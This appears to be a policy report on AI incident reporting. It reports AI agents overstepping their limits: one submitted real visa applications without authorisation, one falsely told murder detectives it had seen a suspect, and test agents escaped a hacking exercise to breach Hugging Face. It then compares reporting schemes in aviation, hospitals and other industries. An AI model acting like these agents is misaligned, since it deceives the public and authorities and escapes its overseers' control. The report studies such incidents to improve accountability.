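| An agent copies passwords on an attacker's hidden instruction | No | Yes |
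| A thief steals a model's weights | No | Yes |

### Applying the definitions

The visa applications fit the definition of a control incident fairly well. Anthropic had directed the model to a practice form, which implied that it should not use the real one, and nobody told it to look for a substitute. The main doubt is whether 20 incomplete applications that the department never processed were "significant", which the definition does not explain. The applications are less clearly a cybersecurity incident, because the model used a public form and compromised no system. However, the federal definition also covers violations of law and of acceptable use policies, so a lawyer could argue that they qualify.

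The false tip is a harder case. Anthropic had told Haiku to carry out tasks on web pages and had not forbidden it to fill in forms, so the company had arguably allowed the submission. But nobody had told the model to claim that it had seen a suspect. Most people would agree that the task implicitly ruled out lying to murder detectives, and the definition covers implicit limits, so the tip was probably a control incident. Although the tip landed in the police spam folder, it was not a near miss, because the model had already acted.

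The NSA's own summary describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, although the joint guidance does not require any effect on outsiders. A company that believed its model's action had minimal impact, as Anthropic did, might conclude from the summary that it had nothing to report. A developer should follow the joint guidance because it contains the formal definition.

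The joint definition is also broader than the one NIST staff proposed in May. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) divided incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from AI misuse or malfunction. The visa applications and the false tip were not attacks on AI, and it is doubtful that either caused harm in the usual sense, so both might have fallen outside these categories.

### Telling those affected, the government and the public

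The three reporting practices address audiences with different needs. An affected organisation needs to know quickly what the agent did to its systems, so it can discard false information or repair a weakness. Anthropic told the police directly and met them the next day. It also agreed to leave organisations unnamed, which is one thing that "coordinating" with them can involve.

Government needs to hear about incidents at several companies to recognise a common problem. In the false-tip case, the affected party was a government body, the police, but they could not be expected to warn other agencies about AI agents filling in forms. Anthropic also briefed the White House. Developers did not yet have a standard federal channel for reporting incidents, and on 15 October the task force assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to design one. Stan reports that the channel should give the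 government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

The public report has to leave out details that would help an attacker. Anthropic left them out and acknowledged that it had given less detail about each case than it otherwise would. Another developer could still learn enough to check whether its own agents had instructions about forms, and whether they could reach a live website when a practice version failed.

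### Gaps identified at NIST's workshop

On 14 May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups to discuss AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the resulting report on 2 November, lists the main areas for further work:

- updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents
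- possible new resources to help model developers prepare
- monitoring and collecting evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying who is responsible among developers, the companies that deploy models and users

The October practices address several of these, particularly monitoring and evidence. They do less for companies that deploy a model somebody else built, since the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test agents. If a travel company's AI assistant submits false visa applications, the travel company may have the customer records while the developer understands the model, and each could reasonably expect the other to tell the State Department.

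NIST's older guidelines have changed slowly. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) says that NIST issued them in 2004 and revised them in 2012 and 2025. They deal with cybersecurity incidents, so even a quick update might not cover an agent that lies on a public form.

Many organisations have not prepared for simpler failures either. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for the workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services warned that organisations were deploying AI faster than they were updating their incident plans. Saul (2026) recommended that they list the accounts and keys an AI system can use, map the data that flows through it, document how it fails, and decide in advance what to disconnect. In his experience, the teams that respond well "did the governance work when it was boring". He sells cloud services to the organisations he was advising,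 but none of these tasks requires buying anything from Amazon.

### A duty with no stated penalty

The White House task force responded to Anthropic's disclosure the same day, telling AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, citing Axios, reports that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

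The task force's leaders also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force discussed no new laws or rules, and the next day the three agencies published their practices, which are voluntary. The meeting started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling the government's approach.

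One federal document therefore described notifying the government as good practice, while another statement described it as an obligation. The first description is closer to the legal position because the task force has no statutory authority, but the second may still influence companies that want government contracts or fear worse regulation. The second statement also does not define "immediately". Anthropic took nine days to tell the police, and the task force did not explain whether that would be too slow.

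More than seven weeks later, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Congress could settle this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, but none had become law by early December.

The agencies also leave a common severity scale to future work and meanwhile recommend that each organisation create its own. Some of the ten practices may apply only to more serious incidents, so a company's scale can affect how much it has to do. Anthropic and the police already disagreed about the false tip, with Anthropic stressing its minimal impact and the police stressing the seriousness of an AI system posing as a person who knew about a homicide. One developer might score the tip as one out of five and another as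 four, and only the second might tell the government.

### Candour as evidence

Anthropic's report, like OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed, could help someone who sues the company. The most useful fact for engineers is probably that the instructions did not rule out form submissions, but a plaintiff could quote it to argue that Anthropic had foreseen several dangers and carelessly omitted an obvious one.

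*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that task force officials, at a meeting on 12 November, recommended that federal agencies ease liability so that companies would disclose more. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent, adds that the relief would last 12 months and could be extended. Officials reportedly feared that existing standards for regulatory action had a "chilling effect" on sharing information.

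This would be a limited safe harbour. A federal agency can agree not to fine a company that reports, but cannot stop a state or a private person from suing. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach four days after the meeting. The 12-month limit might encourage companies to search old records and report what they find before the protection ends, but it would be less reassuring to a company that expects an investigation to last longer.

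Stronger protection for companies could disadvantage the people they harm. No detective followed the false tip, but if one had, an innocent man who matched the description might have had to explain where he was on the night of a murder. He would have wanted Anthropic's records so that he could show how the accusation arose. A safe harbour that covered only the company's written report, as suggested above for SAFE, would leave those records available to him.

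He would first have to learn that an AI model was responsible. Anthropic told the police, but the police did not say which murder the tip concerned, so the victim's family may not know that it was about their relative. The police may have wanted to spare them further distress. Similarly, Anthropic did not name the organisation whose server Claude ran commands on, in order to protect it. Unless the organisation tells its customers, they cannot ask whether the commands touched their data.

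## Voluntary reporting in aviation, hospitals, cybersecurity and chemicals

Most safe harbours and confidential channels for AI incidents are still proposals or too new to judge. Other industries have used similar arrangements for decades, and researchers have counted harms that nobody reported, audited participation, and compared companies that joined a scheme with those that did not.

### From the cockpit to NASA

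In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told United, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the following year. It realised that pilots would hesitate to confess to an agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. It therefore asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to receive the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has run since April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it works:

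1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew sends NASA a report online or by post.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how urgent it is.
3. If it describes a hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA can alert an organisation with the power to fix it, without identifying the reporter.
4. Analysts choose some reports for detailed study, combine those about the same event, and may telephone a reporter with questions.
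5. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, as proof of submission. It removes identifying details and destroys the original.
6. The anonymous account of each event that the analysts studied in detail goes into a public database.

### What the safe harbour covers

A safe harbour can stop an authority from using a report as evidence, reduce the penalty if the authority learns of the event some other way, or keep the report out of private lawsuits. ASRS offers pilots the first two. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that the FAA cannot use the reports in enforcement, with certain exceptions. If the FAA has other evidence, it can still find that a pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

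- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who mishears an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude can keep flying if she reports the mistake to NASA within ten days, even if the controller tells the FAA. The FAA may still put a violation on her record, but it waives the penalty. The waiver does not cover pilots who ignore an instruction on purpose or hit another aircraft.

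The words "should have known" would matter a great deal in a safe harbour for AI developers. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false murder tip nine days after discovering it, but 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic would have qualified for protection under a ten-day limit that ran from discovery. Under the aviation rule, a regulator could argue that adequate monitoring would have found the tip in July, which would make the report late. The aviation wording gives a company less reason to avoid looking for incidents.

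There is some evidence that legal protection encourages reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court. But people's predictions about their own behaviour are often unreliable.

### Two million reports and an unknown number of accidents prevented

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports in total, and NASA had sent 7,436 safety alerts, or one for every 278 reports. About a quarter of the alerts from 2014 to 2023 concerned the condition of airport facilities.

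NASA's examples of successful alerts are modest but specific. In 2023 Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint, enlarge and move an X on a stretch of pavement so that pilots would not mistake the pavement for an active area. An FAA office found that two charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged a correction. Charlotte airport began working with its ramp controllers after one of them gave a crew the wrong taxi instructions. NASA has no authority to order any of these changes.

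Nobody can say with confidence how many accidents ASRS has prevented. Everyone in American aviation can use it, so there is no comparison group, and aircraft, pilot training and collision-warning equipment have also improved over its five decades. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but that doesn't show that flying became safer. Pilots who fear a penalty also have an extra reason to report. The aviation reference page *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against statistical claims based only on the number of reports. In June 2025 the government was still asking pilots how effective they thought the system was.

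The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS by asking NASA to collect confidential reports, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, according to Wei and Heim. Some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. Having NASA receive the reports was therefore not enough to attract most companies. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in designing ASRS, and it could offer every pilot personal protection even if the pilot's employer did not support the system.

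### Harms that hospitals never recorded

Hospitals provide a better test of how much voluntary reports miss, because reviewers can search patients' records for harms that staff did not report. American hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, must track medical errors, but in practice their incident systems depend on nurses and doctors choosing to file reports.

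The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) identified harm in a national sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008, then asked the hospitals for any incident reports about it. Its 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that the hospitals' systems had captured only 14% of the events. Staff had not considered another 61% reportable. The remaining 25% were events of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported in these cases.

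A safe harbour might have helped with that 25% if fear kept people from reporting. It would have done little about the 61%, because people do not report what they do not recognise as an incident. An AI developer could have the same problem if its staff regard an agent's rule-breaking as ordinary test behaviour.

The inspector general repeated the exercise with 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that the reviewers found 299 harmful events and that 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of them.

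| What happened to the event | Number | Share of the 266 |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's systems captured it | 94 | 35% |
| The hospital's systems missed it | About 130 | 49% |
| Unclear | About 42 | 16% |

The later study's 35% also includes events that hospitals found through other forms of surveillance, so the rise from 14% does not mean that staff became two and a half times as willing to report. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events and live monitoring flagged 40%. Hospitals often missed events because they used narrow definitions of harm, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*.

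Hospitals often did not act on the events they captured. Of 48 captured events with enough information to judge, hospitals investigated 17 and made changes after 11. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that the share of Medicare patients who suffered harm in hospital fell only from 27% to about 25% over the decade. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without incident reporting, but the reporting systems did not produce a large improvement.

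Hospitals in the study reported a larger share of harm events when they had a legal duty to do so. According to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside authority, and they reported five (33%). They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 (9%). The numbers are tiny, and the required events were probably more serious, so the duty may not account for the whole difference. Hospitals still failed to report two-thirds of the events they knew about and were required to report.

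### The government's shrinking threat exchange

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages American companies to warn the government and one another about cyberattacks by protecting them from some legal liability for doing so, including under antitrust law. In 2016 the government launched Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that lets participants' computers exchange technical signs of attacks, called indicators, and ways to block them.

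The service is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose inspector general audits it every two years. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2025) gives the number of public and private participants and describes what they shared.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
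| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 depended mostly on one company, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. The 2022 collapse occurred because a federal participant stopped sharing after contributing about nine million indicators. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange could depend on one participant in the same way, and a total would not show it.

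The auditors asked 135 participants for their views of the service. Only ten replied, all private organisations that found it useful. The other 125 may have been less enthusiastic or too busy to answer. The auditors also criticised CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that runs the service, for doing too little to recruit participants.

CISA was meeting its legal duties even as most participants left, so an audit of compliance alone would have missed their departure. DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) and DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) both found that the department had addressed the law's basic requirements, though the later audit found limited progress in the quality of the information. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 2023 that all seven agencies involved had written the required policies and procedures.

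The safe harbour did not prevent this decline, since companies had the same legal protection in 2024 as in 2020. Congress let the protection lapse at the end of September 2025 and has since renewed it only for short periods. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, and industry groups want one that lasts until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

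Daniel's account suggests that companies used to sharing information may keep doing so despite some legal uncertainty, while newcomers, which would include most AI developers outside the Forum, need more reassurance. This is only one person's impression, however, and the short extensions kept most of the protection in place.

The evidence that compulsory reporting reduced harm is stronger. Wei and Heim cite research on state laws that made companies report data breaches to the state's attorney general. These laws reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

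### A chemical industry code without an "iron fist"

American chemical makers adopted a voluntary code, Responsible Care, in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, made the code a condition of membership.

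*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme with more than 100 management practices and few checks. The code required the "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company decide how much. A firm could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to verify the grades. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the code.

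King and Lenox compared the programme's members with chemical companies that had not joined, using the toxic emissions that factories must report to the government. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry can rarely regulate itself effectively without explicit sanctions. A company could join to improve its reputation and leave the work to others, and the shared label made it harder for outsiders to identify the worst polluters.

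Members and non-members may have differed before the programme began. Economists later tried to account for this, using data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants owned by non-members.

According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative defended the programme by saying that the association had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. The poor results therefore apply to the early version of the programme, which relied on self-assessment, as AI safety frameworks largely do.

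Barnett and King found that Responsible Care did reduce the harm that one participant's problems caused the rest of the industry. Companies can therefore have good reason to support a code even if it does not reduce pollution. The programme may also have shown lawmakers what was practical. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, point out that it had much in common with the accident-prevention planning that Congress later made compulsory. Both grew out of the same concern about chemical accidents, so Congress might have passed the law without the programme.

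In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies, through its 33/50 programme, to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, with no penalty for refusing. Industry reached the 50% target a year early. However, the agency measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began, and counted reductions by companies that never joined. It also counted cuts in two ozone-depleting chemicals that the law was already phasing out.

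The programme's precise target made it easy to check whether industry had met it, but it was harder to tell whether the programme was the reason. Economists who compared participants with non-participants disagree about the programme's effect. Some found that participants cut their releases faster, but in most industries the effect largely disappeared once researchers left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals.

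### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim looked for common patterns in how nine American industries report incidents: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They classified each reporting system by its goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, whether harm has occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterwards. They chose industries for their well-developed systems, so the study cannot show how often such systems fail. They also did not weigh the costs of AI incident reporting against its benefits.

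They conclude that one reporting system can rarely be used for both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems, and agencies that cannot punish usually run the voluntary ones. A regulator may also prefer not to hear about incidents that would make its own work look bad.

Compulsory systems generally cover severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in a national database of drug and medical device problems are ones that manufacturers were required to file. Voluntary systems are better suited to near misses, which are far more common. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

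The rules must also be precise. When American car safety regulators were vague about which documents manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the same faults. Developers could exploit a vague AI rule by arguing that a model's unauthorised action was not "significant".

Reporters also need some sign that their reports are useful. NASA publishes lessons from pilots' reports in a monthly newsletter, which received more than 741,000 views in 2023. Hospital staff who report a problem and see nothing change have much less reason to report the next one.

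Sanctions are harder for an industry to arrange by itself because, as King and Lenox explain, antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another. In the American nuclear industry, a regulator could impose them. The operators' industry body inspected plants and twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

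### Why an AI developer is not like a pilot

The FAA can offer pilots the chance to keep their licence and livelihood. A large AI developer may care less about a fine than about lawsuits, lost customers and attention from its rivals. A safe harbour would have to cover more of these risks to have the same effect on a company.

Anonymity also works poorly when there are so few AI developers. NASA receives thousands of reports a month, so a pilot who misread a chart is hard to identify. If an agency reported that an unnamed developer's agents had escaped a hacking test and attacked a platform for sharing AI models, most readers would guess that the developer was OpenAI.

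But having few frontier developers has some advantages. Regulators could inspect them much more closely than the FAA could watch every pilot. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that members of a small group are more likely to contribute even if others do not. A leading developer could lose so much from a disaster at any AI company that it might gain from sharing warnings even with companies that share none. These advantages apply only to frontier developers. Thousands of other companies use their models, and Wei and Heim expect information about incidents to be spread among many of them.

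AI incidents can also be harder to learn from than aviation incidents. An airport can repaint a confusing sign, but a developer may not know why its model broke a rule or how to stop it from doing so again. Wei and Heim observe that there are no agreed methods for classifying or investigating AI incidents. No AI agency has experience comparable to that of NASA's analysts, who together have worked in aviation for more than 600 years.

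Developers can still issue useful warnings before they understand the cause of a problem, as Anthropic did about live web forms. Similarly, the United crew could warn other pilots about the mountain without a theory of human error.

The closest AI equivalent of ASRS would take confidential reports from individual engineers. For example, an OpenAI engineer who disagreed with letting the ExploitGym test continue in June 2026 might have told an outside body. But only a few people may know about such a decision, so their employer could easily guess who had reported it. Wei and Heim also note that labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, while AI companies have almost no unions.

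Unlike hospitals, developers can record nearly everything their agents do, so an outside reviewer could copy the hospital studies. Suppose the reviewer picked 10,000 test runs at random and found 40 control incidents, of which the developer had logged 14. The developer's system would have caught 35%, the same share as the hospitals' systems in 2018. Repeating the check each year would show whether reporting was improving. METR's random check of OpenAI's records worked similarly, but it required OpenAI's consent.

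### CSET's three channels

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew on incident reporting in health, transport and cybersecurity for *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. It found that systems built around only one or two kinds of reporting leave gaps, and proposed combining three. The table adds an AI example for each kind.

| Channel | Who reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
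| Mandatory | Organisations, when regulations require it | OpenAI reports that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Voluntary | Individuals and groups, following published guidelines | An engineer reports that a test agent could reach a live government form |
| Citizen | The public, journalists and watchdogs | Epoch AI reports that somebody's agents tried to exploit its website |

All three would send reports to an independent body outside the company. The federal government would set minimum requirements, and agencies could add to them. For example, a health regulator might ask about injuries to patients, and a transport regulator about road conditions. Shared minimum requirements would help avoid the confusion in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, according to Wei and Heim.

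CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents. The precedent in transport is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. A similar AI agency would need a legal right to records and interviews, which METR lacked when it investigated the Hugging Face breach.

The proposal must address the conflict between learning and punishment that Wei and Heim describe. Engineers may not send voluntary reports if they believe the recipient will pass them to a regulator. American aviation avoids much of this problem by having airlines report certain accidents to the FAA while individual pilots report to NASA. Similarly, one agency could receive compulsory reports from AI companies and another could receive confidential reports from their staff.

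Adding reporting channels would not help with incidents that nobody notices. American hospitals already have compulsory and voluntary reporting, and still missed about half of the harm in the 2018 sample. CSET suggests exploring automated data collection, which might work better for AI agents than for patients. A developer's systems could file a record whenever a test agent reached an unapproved website, without waiting for an engineer to decide whether it mattered.
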